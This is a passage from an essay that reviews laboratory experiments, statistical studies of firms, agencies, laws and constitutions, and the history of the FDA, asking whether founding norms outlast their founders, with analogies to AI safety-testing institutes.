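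Their explanation was that each newcomer gave estimates slightly lower than those of the people already in the group. Suppose three members say 12 inches and a newcomer, who would have said 4 if alone, says 11. The next newcomer hears 12, 12 and 11, and goes a little lower. Nobody rejects the norm, but it keeps falling. Random copying errors would have raised the estimates about as often as they lowered them, so the steady fall must come from what people see for themselves.

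### Moderate and extreme norms

In *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (1976), MacNeil and Sherif suspected that the planted norm had been too odd to last. Estimates of this light normally spread over about 7 inches, but the confederates had kept theirs within one inch. They therefore repeated the experiment with norms 7 inches wide. The confederates' estimates ranged from 9 to 15 inches and centred on 12 in the moderate condition, and ranged from 15 to 21 and centred on 18 in the extreme condition. Groups without confederates, which settled on their own norms, averaged about 4.75 inches over eight generations.

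The participants were male high-school students aged 16 to 19 who did not know one another. Four sat in the dark together and each called out 30 estimates. During a five-minute rest, one left and a new participant came in. The groups with confederates started with three, lost one after each generation, and then continued for eight generations without any. MacNeil and Sherif ran each condition twice, with 11 ordinary participants in each run, or 66 altogether.

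| Generation | Moderate norm: average estimate | Moderate norm: estimates within planted range | Extreme norm: average estimate | Extreme norm: estimates within planted range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last confederate present | 11.8 in. | 97% | 16.9 in. | 79% |
| 1st after the last confederate left | 11.2 in. | 91% | 15.9 in. | 63% |
| 2nd | 10.6 in. | 83% | 13.1 in. | 28% |
| 3rd | 10.5 in. | 74% | 10.6 in. | 18% |
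| 4th | 9.9 in. | 72% | 8.2 in. | 5% |
| 5th | 9.9 in. | 65% | 7.6 in. | 2% |
| 6th | 8.2 in. | 37% | 7.0 in. | 1% |
| 7th | 8.1 in. | 37% | 7.1 in. | 1% |
| 8th | 7.3 in. | 27% | 6.5 in. | 2% |

In each of the first three generations after the confederates, at least one member had sat beside a confederate and heard the norm directly. By the fourth, all of those members had left. In that generation, 72% of estimates still fell within the moderate range, but only 5% within the extreme one. An oversight body would reach the equivalent stage when the founder's own recruits had gone and only people hired after the founder's departure remained.

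From then on, the groups that had started with the extreme norm, set by confederates who said 18 inches, also gave lower estimates than the groups that had started with the moderate norm of 12 inches, so the extreme norm had less lasting effect. If this holds outside the laboratory, a founder who demands far more than successors would choose for themselves may leave a weaker norm than one who asks for somewhat more.

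By the eighth generation, the differences among the three conditions were no longer statistically significant, although the moderate groups' median was still 3 inches above that of the groups without confederates. With only two runs per condition, the experiment provides very little evidence, and the test could easily have missed a real difference.

It is also unclear whether Jacobs and Campbell's norm failed to last because its range was narrow. MacNeil and Sherif never compared a narrow norm with a wide one in their own laboratory, and they seated participants 16 feet from the light, twice as far as in 1961, which affects how much it seems to move. Their explanation is still plausible, because their extreme norm was at least as far from people's unprompted estimates as the 1961 norm was, and more than 90% of newcomers' estimates fell within it while two or more confederates were present.

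### How a norm becomes arbitrary without changing

MacNeil and Sherif call a norm "arbitrary" when it differs from what people would settle on under present conditions without the influence of older members. A norm can therefore become more arbitrary without anyone altering it. Their example comes from the United States Army, where enlisted men once addressed officers in the third person: "Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?" Old soldiers at first got Second World War conscripts to do the same, but after a year of war only a few old-timers still did.

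MacNeil and Sherif think the custom seemed strange because Americans had no general habit of speaking that way, an enlisted man now had a better chance of becoming an officer, and huge numbers of civilians had joined. Their account does not separate these causes, but it suggests that a norm may fail when circumstances and staff change together, even if it would have survived either change alone. Recruits who join a developer when rivals release a model every month may find four weeks of outside testing just as strange.

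### The measured decay compared with simple copying

Under simple copying, each cohort passes on the same fraction of a norm, such as the 90% in the earlier example. Subtracting 4.75 inches from the average estimate in the light experiments leaves the part that the confederates added, which can be compared with this pattern.

With the moderate norm, the confederates' addition fell from 7.05 inches when the last confederate was present to 2.55 inches eight generations later. That is equivalent to a constant loss of about 12% a generation, close to the 10% in the example. With the extreme norm, the addition fell from 12.15 inches to 1.75, equivalent to a loss of just over 21% a generation.

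The rate of loss changed over time, though. Over the first four generations without confederates, the moderate norm lost about 7.5% a generation and the extreme norm lost 27%. Over the next four, both lost 16% a generation. Simple copying therefore describes the early generations poorly.

One possible reason is that the early groups still contained people who had heard the confederates. Those who learned the moderate norm directly held to it quite well, while those who learned the extreme norm never fully accepted it and dropped it quickly. Once everyone who had heard the confederates was gone, both norms faded at the same rate. At 16% a generation, half of what remains disappears in about four generations, the time a group of four takes to replace all its members. The matching rates may be due to chance, since each norm had only two runs.

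Neither norm became more stable with age, and the moderate one faded faster later on than at first. Participants in the dark room built up no equipment or contracts that could have made the norms harder to abandon with use.

### When an easier rule is available

Many oversight norms take effort to follow, whereas estimating 12 inches takes no more effort than estimating 4. In *Fate of Arbitrary Traditions in a Laboratory Microculture*, Weick and Gilfillan (1971) tested how much this effort matters. Three men each chose a number from 0 to 10, and the three numbers had to add up to a target the experimenter announced. The players could not communicate, so they needed a shared procedure. If the target was 17, for example, two might always choose 5 and leave the third to choose 7.

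Weick and Gilfillan gave some groups of players an easy procedure and others a complicated one, then replaced one player at a time for 11 generations. At least 25 procedures would have worked, so any particular one was arbitrary. The groups given a complicated procedure had changed to an easier one by the fourth generation, the first without any original member. The groups given an easy procedure kept it to the end, even though other procedures were just as easy.

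Coordination probably explains why the easy procedures lasted. A player who switched methods alone would have made the total wrong, so nobody gained by experimenting. The same need for agreement helps preserve English spelling, which MacNeil and Sherif offer as an arbitrary norm that has survived centuries of complaint. But coordination did not save the complicated procedures. It seems to protect a rule against equally convenient alternatives, but much less against ones that save everybody work.

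According to MacNeil and Sherif, the experimenters told every newcomer the group's procedure, so newcomers did not have to learn it from their colleagues. In practice, the players still drifted away from the complicated procedures. Similarly, a handbook that every new tester reads on the first day may fail to preserve a laborious test if a shorter one appears to do the job.

Whether people can see that the shorter test works matters a great deal. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the early 1950s, people judged which lines were the same length while confederates unanimously gave wrong answers. Only about 37% of the judgments followed the confederates, because people could see the right answer. In the experiments with the light, people could not check their answers and relied on one another much more.

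Safety testing has features of both tasks. It is hard to tell whether four weeks of testing made a model safer, which should make new staff rely on experienced colleagues. But the drawbacks of spending four weeks on testing are easy to see, so the norm needs colleagues who can explain it.

### The authority of an office

The confederates in the light experiments posed as ordinary participants. A norm that decays when it rests only on one person's example might last longer with an organisation behind it. Zucker (1977) tested this in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* by varying whether the first speaker appeared to be a private individual, a member of an organisation, or the holder of an office in it.

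She measured how uniform people's understanding remained from one generation to the next, how well they maintained it, and how strongly they resisted attempts to change it. She predicted that all three would increase as the setting became more institutional, and the results strongly supported this. People treated a standard from an office holder less as somebody's opinion and more as a fact about how things were done there.

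This is the most encouraging laboratory finding for anyone who wants a founding norm to survive. Zucker (1987) later defined an institution by two elements. People experience a pattern of action as a rule outside themselves, and the pattern belongs to a formal structure that does not depend on particular people. If a director gets early access to models by phoning chief executives, her practice has neither element unless developers come to expect such calls from whoever runs the institute.

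Zucker's office existed only for the experiment, and nobody's career or budget depended on it. The result is more impressive because such weak authority still had an effect. But a norm about a light is easy for an office to support, because following it is no burden. The experiment gives no reason to think that a title would have preserved Weick and Gilfillan's complicated procedures.

The authority of an office can also help a successor who wants to abandon the norm. If staff accept four weeks of testing because the director says so, they may accept two days of testing because the next director says so.

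### Advice, history and pay

Later experiments let people advise their successors, whereas the confederates in the earlier ones could only call out distances in the dark. Andrew Schotter and Barry Sopher reported one in 2003 in *Social Learning and Coordination Conventions in Intergenerational Games*. Pairs of players wanted to make matching choices but disagreed about which match was better. Each pair played once, and then a new pair replaced them. Depending on the condition, the new pair could see what earlier pairs had done, read advice from their predecessors, or both.

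In the experiment, advice did far more than the record of past play to establish conventions. An archive of old test reports may therefore be a poor substitute for advice from a departing head of testing. But the players had a reason to advise well, because they earned more if their successors did well, while a minister who has just lost an election to a rival has no such stake in the rival's success.

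Roberto Weber's *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups* (2006) concerns the arrival of newcomers. In his game, each player chose a level of effort, and everyone's payoff depended on the lowest level chosen. Large groups usually end up at low effort, while pairs usually keep effort high. Weber began with pairs and added people slowly, and some of these groups kept effort high at sizes where groups formed all at once fail, provided the newcomers knew how the group had played before they joined.

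Nobody left Weber's groups, so the experiment shows how newcomers can weaken a norm even while its founders are present. Young oversight bodies may grow quickly, and one that doubles its staff in a year could lose a demanding practice without any founder resigning, particularly if the new staff never see how the existing staff work.

Baum and colleagues added pay and let people talk freely. They recruited 278 students at the University of California, Davis, and had groups of four solve anagrams. Every 12 minutes the longest-serving member left and a newcomer joined, for 10 to 15 generations. Before each anagram the group had to agree on a red or blue card. Solving a red anagram earned each member 10 cents, and solving a blue one earned each member 25 cents but was followed by a break of one, two or three minutes, when nobody could earn anything.

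Since an anagram took about a minute, a group that always chose red would earn about $1.20 per member in 12 minutes. A group that always chose blue would earn about $1.50 per member with one-minute breaks, $1.00 with two-minute breaks and 75 cents with three-minute breaks. With two- or three-minute breaks, choosing blue therefore earned more immediately but less over the whole generation. Skipping a safety test might likewise bring an immediate gain but a worse result overall.

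Baum and colleagues ran six groups with each length of break. With three-minute breaks, all six strongly preferred red by the fourth generation, when each still had one original member. With two-minute breaks, most groups preferred red, but two later shifted strongly towards blue. With one-minute breaks, the groups weakly preferred blue and their choices fluctuated a lot. The groups agreed most closely where the better choice had the largest advantage, about 45 cents per member per generation.

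People can build and teach a norm of giving up immediate gain even while a group's membership keeps changing. But they did so most reliably when the reward was large and arrived within minutes, so the experiment provides little reassurance that a norm of stopping when safeguards are not ready would last.

The observers also recorded what members told newcomers and whether their explanations of the game were right or wrong. They called the wrong ones "mythology". This record is useful because a group can hand down a sound practice with a false reason for it. If the payoffs then changed, a newcomer who had learned the false reason would find it hard to notice that the practice no longer served its purpose.

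### What the experiments leave out

Most of the experiments on the light and the number game isolate turnover by removing nearly everything that makes it important elsewhere. The participants estimating the light had no money at stake and wanted to do well in front of others and to be less uncertain. Nobody outside the room could abolish the group or order it to adopt another norm, and the group had no customers or rivals. Baum and colleagues paid participants small sums, but everyone in a group earned the same amount, so no member profited from breaking a norm at another's expense.

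Chester Insko and colleagues ran an experiment closer to politics in the early 1980s. Groups of four, called villages, made and traded origami, and one village had more power than the other two. Newcomers replaced members about every 20 minutes. The experimenters recorded talk about strikes, slowdowns and sabotage as well as about production. According to Baum and colleagues, output rose over the generations and experienced members reliably kept instructing newcomers. Conflict did not stop members from passing on norms. But the power belonged to a neighbouring village, and nobody used it to choose another village's new members.

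The experiments also mostly lack written rules. A participant who doubted the 12-inch norm had no charter to consult or court to complain to. The light experiments therefore test whether a practice persists without written support. They are a fair comparison for a director's unwritten habits but a poor one for a statutory duty.

The short timescale probably biases the results in both directions. A generation lasted minutes, so members had no time to forget the norm, which helps it survive, but they also had no time to build a career around it, which would have given them a reason to defend it. MacNeil and Sherif concede that people are far less involved in judging a light than in politics or religion, where attitudes can persist for generations after they have stopped being useful. A professional evaluator who believes that a shortened test could lead to deaths would presumably defend the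 longer one harder than a teenager defends an estimate of 12 inches.

The most serious omission is that none of the experiments chose newcomers for disagreeing with the existing norm, whereas a new government may appoint a director for that reason. MacNeil and Sherif assigned participants to generations at random. The newcomers in the dark room were also outnumbered three to one by people who had been there longer and seemed to know the task. An incoming director, however, has authority over the people who would teach her the norm, and if Zucker's finding applies, they will give extra weight to what she tells them.

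## Statistical studies of firms, agencies and laws

Boards and governments sometimes choose a leader to change things. Records of real firms and agencies include such cases, which the experiments left out, although founders of real organizations rarely leave at random.

Almost none of this research concerns safety testing, but it can draw on many more cases. Thousands of firms and hundreds of agencies have lost their first leaders, compared with a handful of AI oversight bodies.

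### Founders' plans for their start-ups

In the mid-1990s, the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies studied Silicon Valley technology firms with at least ten employees, most of them no more than ten years old. In *Labor Pains*, Baron, Hannan and Burton (2001) used the project to examine one kind of founding norm, the founder's idea of how the firm should treat its staff. Interviewers asked founders what model of organisation they had in mind when they started the firm, then asked the current chief executive what model the firm had now.

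The founders' answers differed on what would keep employees at the firm, how it would select them, and what would control their work. About 70% of the founders gave answers that matched or nearly matched one of five models.

| Founder's model | What keeps employees | Basis for hiring | What controls the work | Firms founded on it | Share still using it in 1994–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Colleagues and shared culture | 50 | 52% |
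| Commitment | Emotional attachment to the firm | Cultural fit | Colleagues and shared culture | 21 | 71% |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 15 | 53% |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | Direct supervision | 10 | 40% |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 9 | 67% |

The commitment and bureaucratic models lasted best, although they are nearly opposites. The commitment model relies on affection and shared values, while the bureaucratic model relies on written procedure. This fits the theories that norms last because people come to value them or because formal rules support them, but the groups are very small. If one more bureaucratic firm had changed its model, the share that kept it would have dropped from 67% to 56%.

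Among firms where a founder was still chief executive, 64% had kept the original model on all three points, compared with 24% of firms where someone else was. This comparison is probably the closest the literature comes to a direct estimate of how founding norms fare after founders hand over.

The estimate is still rough. More than a third of the firms run by founders had also changed their model, so if the two groups were otherwise alike, slightly under half of the changes at the other firms would have happened even if their founders had stayed. The groups were probably not alike, since investors may replace a founder because they want a different kind of company. Haveman and Khaire (2004) note that organisations often change strategy after founders leave, partly because successors typically come from outside.

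The interviews recorded what leaders said they intended, which is closer to a norm's wording than to its practice. Practice seems to have been harder to change. In earlier work on the same firms, Baron and his co-authors had found that a founder's original model predicted how much management and administration the firm later had, while the current chief executive's model did not. A new leader can apparently announce a new way of running a company while its structure still reflects the old one.

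### The price of changing the model

Of the 173 firms in the project, 101 supplied usable figures on staff turnover, covering 327 periods of up to a year. Baron and colleagues compared turnover with how many of three points in the founder's model the firm had changed. Their simplest regression predicted that a firm would lose about 7% of its staff a year if it had changed none of them and about 21% if it had changed all three. The article reports a gap of only 3.92 percentage points because it squares the increase in the square root of turnover instead of comparing the two predicted rates. The association remained about as strong after they accounted for changes of chief executive, the firm's age and its growth.

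If 7% of a firm's staff left each year, three-quarters of the original staff would still be there after four years, compared with only 39% if 21% left each year. The extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees. An organisation that drops one founding norm may therefore lose the people best able to teach newcomers the others.

The researchers did not know when each firm had changed its model, so high turnover might have prompted the change. Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006) reduced this problem in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* by following the firms until June 2001 and relating earlier changes to later events. Among 154 firms, changing the founder's model roughly tripled the risk of failure. Hiring an outsider as chief executive had no appreciable effect on failure, although it slowed the growth of market value among firms that went public.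 In this sample, a firm could lose its founder without much added risk of failure if it kept the founder's model. However, firms already heading for trouble may have been more likely to try a new model, which could also explain why firms that changed models failed more often.

If changing a norm makes an organisation more likely to close, researchers who study only organisations that are still open will overestimate how long norms last, an error called survivorship bias. Suppose 50 of 100 firms keep their founding norm and 50 drop it. Ten of the firms that kept it later close, as do 30 of those that dropped it. A researcher who studies the 60 remaining firms will find that 40 have their original norm and conclude that two-thirds of firms keep their founding norms, although only half of the original 100 did.

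The Stanford researchers could interview only firms that had survived long enough to be on their list, so their figures for how many kept the original model may be too high. Hannan and colleagues avoided a related error in their failure estimate by counting only failures that happened after a firm entered the sample. The sample still omits firms that changed their models and closed before anyone interviewed them.

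A start-up's new chief executive has a practical reason to keep the founder's employment model, because changing it risks failure. A safety norm may not have the same protection, because dropping it can bring in revenue sooner.

### Founders who died

*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (Kim and Kim, 2024) examines unplanned exits by comparing American start-ups that lost a founder to premature death with similar start-ups that did not. It counts a move to another industry or location as a major change. Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded* reports that the sample covered 33,000 start-ups between 1990 and 2015, and that the chance of a major change fell by about 24% after a founder's death. For example, if 10 in 100 firms would otherwise have moved or switched industry, fewer than 8 would do so after losing a founder. The effect was larger in recessions.

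Losing a founder made these firms less likely to change, whereas the Stanford firms were more likely to have changed their employment model if a founder was no longer in charge. The results may differ because the two projects measured different things, since a company can move to another city without treating its staff differently. The way the founder left may also matter, because a board that replaces a founder has often decided that the firm needs a new direction, while a founder's death involves no such decision.

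Kim and Kim suggest that founders are unusually able to bring together the people and money a major change requires. The effect was weaker when the founder had long experience in the firm's industry, perhaps because such founders were attached to the existing business. Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* adds that the researchers found no evidence that people other than founders meaningfully affected change.

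This suggests that an oversight body risks policy drift. If the founder was the only person who could persuade staff, ministers and developers to accept a new kind of test, the body may keep using the old tests unrevised after she leaves.

The deaths of founders also affect who stays to carry on a norm. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a working paper based on US Census data, also uses premature deaths and finds that they significantly increase staff turnover. The effect is larger in older and bigger start-ups, and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. This counts against the idea that a founder's exit matters only in a firm's first year or two. A firm may have settled procedures by its tenth year, but it also has employees who have worked for the founder all that time.

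### Corporate culture over two decades

In *Set in Stone*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 6,917 American public firms between 2002 and 2021. They measured culture from the question-and-answer part of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. A computer program scored each firm every year by how much of the language concerned innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork, and they added up the five scores.

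They then sorted firms into four groups by score and followed each group for ten years. The gap between the highest and lowest groups shrank from 14.2 points to 8.1, or 57% of its original size. Most of the narrowing happened in the first few years. If culture lost a constant share each year, as in the copying model, the groups would have kept converging steadily. The pattern looks more like culture has a short-lived part and a lasting part, though some of the early narrowing may reflect firms that were having an unusual year when they were sorted.

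Constant differences between firms accounted for 86% of the explained variation in culture, and differences among chief executives for 13%. The calculation does not show how much of the 86% came from founders, because firms also differ permanently in other ways, such as industry. Another analysis covered firms that had employed one of 117 chief executives who had led more than one company. In that analysis, the firm accounted for 95% of the explained variation and the chief executive for 1%.

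To get closer to founding conditions, Li and colleagues compared a firm's culture in the year it first sold shares to the public with its culture in later years. After adjusting for industry, size, age and other firm characteristics, they found that a firm whose initial score was one standard deviation higher scored about 0.45 standard deviations higher in later years. The link persisted when they excluded years in which a founder was still chief executive or on the board, but it weakened somewhat over time.

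That is useful evidence that early culture can outlast a founder's formal role, but many of the firms were no longer young when their culture was first measured. The median firm was nine years old when it went public, and the mean age was almost 18. Some founders had probably left before the first measurement, and norms that lasted only a few years had probably disappeared. Li and colleagues got similar results for firms that went public within ten years of founding, though from a smaller sample.

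The measure also depends heavily on what executives say, so it mostly tracks whether their wording persists. A company can talk about integrity for 20 years while its conduct gets worse. Scores based on employees' anonymous reviews showed similar persistence, so the result is less likely to reflect only a rehearsed way of talking to investors. Even so, a general emphasis on quality is weak evidence that staff still carry out a particular test.

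This persistence seems partly due to firms choosing leaders who suit them. Li and colleagues examined 2,942 changes of chief executive and estimated each person's attitude to uncertainty from the national origin of their surname, a crude guide to anyone's values. New chief executives who fitted the firm's culture poorly were more likely to leave within three years. A board can keep choosing people like the founder, but a newly elected government may not want to.

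Founders' bad habits can outlast them too. After Travis Kalanick stepped down as head of the taxi company Uber, his successor, Dara Khosrowshahi, tried to soften its aggressive culture. A year later he acknowledged that progress was much slower than he had hoped.

Founding norms may be less likely to last in a fast-changing environment. Li and colleagues cite work by Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn, which found that people held on to traditions more where the climate differed less from one 20-year generation to the next between the years 500 and 1900. In unstable climates, inherited customs were less likely to suit the next generation, and people adapted faster. Li and colleagues suggest that major technological or regulatory changes, both of which AI oversight bodies face, could loosen a firm's culture in the same way.

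### What successors inherit

Some imprints attach to a particular job. In *Leaving a Legacy* (2007), Diane Burton and Christine Beckman studied whether the first person to hold a job in a young firm affected how long later holders stayed. They compared each successor's background with the first holder's and with what was usual for that kind of job elsewhere. Successors who resembled the first holder left less often, even if their background was unusual for the job, and those who matched both left least often.

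If an institute's first head of testing is a former hacker, people there may come to expect a former hacker in the job, and an excellent manager from the civil service may struggle in it. Burton and Beckman measured how long successors stayed, not whether they worked the same way as their predecessors, so their study is only indirect evidence on whether working practices last. But it suggests how a founder could influence appointments even after losing any say in them.

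Memories of former leaders can also influence staff. In *Organizational Ghosts*, Bednar and Brown (2023) collected qualitative data from two merging organisations. Staff at each still admired a former chief executive, though neither leader was a founder. They remembered conversations with these leaders, or imagined what they would have said, and used this to defend their own organisation's values and disparage the alternatives. Continuing routines and physical reminders helped sustain the leaders' influence. Two organisations are too few to show how common this is, and people would be particularly likely to invoke an old leader during a merger.

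Bednar and Brown also recount an older comparison by Harrison Trice and Janice Beyer. Alcoholics Anonymous had built its founder's values into its structure and procedures, and his death had little effect on its work. At the National Council of Alcoholism, the founder's successor "diluted and confused" her influence, and the organisation fell into conflict and fragmented. The contrast suggests that norms last longer when founders build them into an organisation's routines, though the two bodies differed in many other ways.

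De Cuyper, Clarysse and Phillips (2020), in *Imprinting Beyond the Founding Phase*, observed a social venture whose founders left soon after starting it. Its members maintained the founders' imprint by reinforcing it in their everyday dealings, while the new leaders reworked it and added new elements. De Cuyper and colleagues call the result a "sedimented imprint", with later layers on top of the first. The original imprint persisted, but its function and the way it showed itself changed.

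This is a single case, chosen for close observation, so it cannot show how often founding norms survive. But close observation revealed something that a count of surviving norms would miss. A researcher with a checklist could have visited the venture before and after, found the founders' imprint both times and recorded it as persistent. Whether a norm still serves its original purpose is easier to judge by watching people work, which may be why the large statistical studies hardly measure it.

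### How long government agencies last

Research on imprinting has concentrated on companies. Naseer and Heine, in *Inertia and Public Bureaucracy*, extend the idea to government with a formal model in which officials seek larger budgets but early policy choices limit how they do so. They conclude that reformers should treat self-interested officials and inherited constraints as separate problems. The model contains no data, though, and statistical studies of agencies mostly examine the simpler question of whether an agency still exists.

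Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) examined 175 organisations that existed within American federal departments in 1923. Fifty years later, 148 of them (85%) were still there, an average loss of about a third of 1% a year. Kaufman became widely known for the idea that governments create agencies but rarely close them.

David Lewis reached almost the opposite conclusion in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002). He followed more than 400 federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 and found that 62% had been terminated. Political turnover was a major cause, as agencies were more likely to be terminated when their opponents came to power.

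Much of the disagreement between Kaufman and Lewis comes from which agencies they counted. Kaufman started with agencies that already existed in 1923, many of them decades old, so the weakest agencies from each earlier period had already closed. He also compared lists from two years, so an agency that Congress created in 1933 and closed in 1943 appears on neither list. The New Deal and the Second World War produced many short-lived agencies. Lewis tracked each agency from its creation, so his data include those that closed early.

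Kaufman also concentrated on units within executive departments, while Lewis included bodies outside them. Kaufman counted an organisation as surviving as long as a recognisable boundary around a group of people remained unbroken, even if nearly everything inside it changed. By that standard, an institute with a new name, a new mission and entirely new staff might still count as a survivor.

Lewis's figure is the better guide for a newly created AI institute, because Kaufman's method excludes the early years, when the risk of closure is high. But neither tested whether a norm's wording, practice or purpose persisted. Closure is only a rough sign that a norm has been lost, because an agency can stay open after abandoning its founders' rules, and a closed agency's staff can take its methods to a new agency.

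Lewis tested an important part of the theory of structural choice in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management in the United States* (2004). He found that agencies whose creators had insulated them from presidential control lasted longer than other agencies. This supports the case for founders seeking legal protection. But politicians may give the strongest protection to agencies that already have powerful supporters, who might have preserved them without it.

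In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked federal domestic programmes established between 1971 and 2003 and found a political pattern similar to the one for agencies. Programmes were more vulnerable to cuts and termination when the partisan make-up of Congress had moved away from that of the Congress that created them. This is consistent with coalition drift, in which a programme may be in danger once its founders lose their majority, even if some of them remain in Congress.

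### Enforcement under new leaders

The strongest statistical evidence that practice follows current leaders comes from *The Dynamics of Political Control of the Bureaucracy* (1991), by Dan Wood and Richard Waterman. They tracked what seven American federal agencies did during the late Carter and early Reagan administrations, rather than whether the agencies survived, using records of output such as inspections, complaints handled and penalties.

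Wood and Waterman used dated records of the agencies' work to compare the timing of changes in output with the timing of political events. Suppose an agency issues about 100 penalties a month for three years. A new head arrives in May and the number falls to 60 by July, but Congress does not cut the budget until the following January. The budget cut cannot explain the fall unless staff expected it. Wood and Waterman estimated such shifts while allowing for trends and for the tendency of one month's output to resemble the previous month's.

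All seven agencies responded to political pressure. Appointing new leaders was the most important means of control, ahead of budgets, new legislation, signals from Congress and reorganisation. An agency's enforcement could therefore rise or fall noticeably while its legal mandate stayed essentially the same.

Wood and Waterman found that an agency's current head can shift its activity quickly, so a founder's practice may change each time the post changes hands. Their results do not show that founders' practices had survived until 1980 and then collapsed, because most of the agencies had had several leaders by then and the study did not compare their output with founding practice.

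Counts of output also don't measure quality. An agency might issue fewer penalties because it has stopped looking for violations, or because it now pursues only a few serious ones.

There is at least one exception. In *Principals, Bureaucrats, and Responsiveness in Clean Air Enforcements* (1988), Wood examined how the Environmental Protection Agency enforced air pollution rules under Reagan. He concluded that elected politicians have limited influence over an agency with ample resources and staff eager to use them, and that enforcement can even move in the opposite direction from what the politicians want. Committed staff can therefore protect a practice from a hostile leader, at least for a while. An institute with a few dozen employees on short contracts would be much less able to resist.

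### Laws that only just passed

It is hard to tell why a law has lasted, because popular laws both pass easily and stay in force. A measure that won 80% of the vote may still be in force 40 years later only because people still like it. Zach Freitas-Groff's *Persistence in Policy* dealt with this problem by tracing more than 800 policies that American states had put to narrowly decided referendums since 1900.

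Comparing many votes that fell just above or just below the 50% line is called a regression discontinuity design. A measure that gets 50.3% of the vote has practically the same public support as one that gets 49.7%, and rain in one city or a confusing leaflet could have reversed either result, but only the first becomes law. If measures that barely passed are much more likely to be in force decades later than measures that barely failed, the original decision is the most likely reason.

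Freitas-Groff found that passing a referendum raised the chance that a policy was in force 20, 40 or even 100 years later by more than 40 percentage points. The gap would be about this large if, for example, 80% of policies that narrowly passed and 40% of those that narrowly failed were in force after several decades. Policies that failed can be in force later because a legislature or another referendum may adopt them.

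This is some of the best causal evidence that an early decision can outlast the people who made it. It also fits poorly with the idea that rules last only as long as they have committed defenders. Freitas-Groff argues that people largely stop paying attention to an issue after a vote and neither side raises it again, so the outcome stands whether or not a majority would now choose it. He found similar persistence for legislation in Congress and the American states, and for referendums in other countries, so the result does not seem to depend on the special authority of a direct vote.

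Checking whether a policy is legally in force mainly shows whether its wording has survived. A state could keep a law but stop enforcing it, as Wood and Waterman's study of agencies suggests. The mechanism also works only if public attention moves on. A rule that delays an AI company's most valuable product gets its executives' attention at every release. A duty to publish an annual report on testing, which costs little and interests few people, might be more likely to last through neglect.

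### The lifespan of constitutions

Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton found in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009) that national constitutions written since 1789 have typically lasted only 19 years. This is short for texts that should be the hardest to displace, since they usually include special rules against changing them. Thomas Jefferson had proposed the same 19-year limit for every constitution in 1789, so that one generation would not bind the next. Many constitutions ended while some of their drafters were still alive, so the departure of founders can hardly be the main cause.

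Elkins and colleagues used survival models, which estimate how various conditions affect the chance that a constitution will end in a given year. They counted constitutions still in existence at the end of the study period as having lasted at least until then. Leaving these out would have made constitutions look too fragile, the opposite of the error caused by studying only survivors.

Wars, coups and other upheavals made constitutions more likely to be replaced, but design mattered too. Constitutions lasted longer when more groups helped draft and approve them, when they were easier to amend, and when they were more detailed. Inclusion gives more people a reason to defend the text. Detail may help because it settles disputes in advance and because groups have to put effort into negotiating it.

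The finding on amendment adds to the case against protecting a rule with many veto players. If a text is too hard to revise, people who need to change one clause may eventually replace all of it. However, countries with calmer politics may find it easier to write inclusive and flexible constitutions, so copying those features may not make another country's constitution last as long.

These lifespans also measure how long a constitution's text stays in force, not whether the government follows it. The Soviet constitution of 1936 remained in force for 41 years, more than twice the typical life, although the state did not honor its guarantee of freedom of speech.

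## Histories of five older regulators

A single regulator's history can show whether people still follow its original rules, because laws, court rulings and staff accounts document the same norm from different perspectives. Five regulators, of medicines, embryo research, genetic engineering, nuclear power and consumer finance, each had a founding norm specific enough to trace after its founders left.

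### Staged drug trials at the Food and Drug Administration

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) dates from 1906. According to the magazine Asterisk, the agency spent its first three decades mostly checking labels and looking for adulterated products. In 1938 Congress gave it the power to approve drugs before sale, and in 1962 the power to judge whether they work.

The 1962 law followed the thalidomide disaster. Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, had refused to allow the sedative onto the American market, while thousands of children in Europe and Australia had severe birth defects because their mothers took it. The new law required drug makers to prove effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". In 1963 the FDA issued regulations that divided human testing into three phases, and this phased testing became its founding norm. In phase 1, researchers give the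 drug to a few people to find a safe dose. In phase 2, they try it on patients with the disease. In phase 3, they test it on many more patients, usually against a placebo or an existing treatment. A company must send the FDA its plans before the first person takes the drug, and the agency can stop a trial.

FDA staff had to invent much of the practice. Linda Bren wrote for the agency in 2007 that most people didn't know how to run a controlled trial when the law first required one, and that FDA experts spent years correcting the faults. Staff also reviewed the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962, and by the early 1970s had forced about 600 ineffective ones off the market.

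The political founders were soon gone. Senator Estes Kefauver, who led the campaign for the law, and President Kennedy, who signed it, both died in 1963, and the FDA's commissioner, George Larrick, retired in 1965. But Kelsey worked at the agency until 2005, so for four decades newcomers could learn the norm from someone who had helped create it. The norm's early survival is therefore weak evidence of what happens once every founder has left.

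The political scientist Daniel Carpenter offers another reason why it lasted in *Reputation and Power*. He argues that the FDA's power comes mainly from its reputation for competence and vigilance, which it cultivated among audiences including the public, Congress, scientists and drug companies. He called Kelsey's refusal the most vivid event in building that reputation, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010).

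In an interview with Pharmaceutical Executive, Carpenter divided the agency's power into three kinds. Directive power lets it give companies orders, such as to meet manufacturing standards. Gatekeeping power comes from its veto over new drugs, and works even when the agency does nothing, because a company may abandon a promising drug in phase 2 if it expects a refusal. Conceptual power lets it shape the vocabulary and methods of a whole field, as it did, in one of his examples, with the three phases of drug trials.

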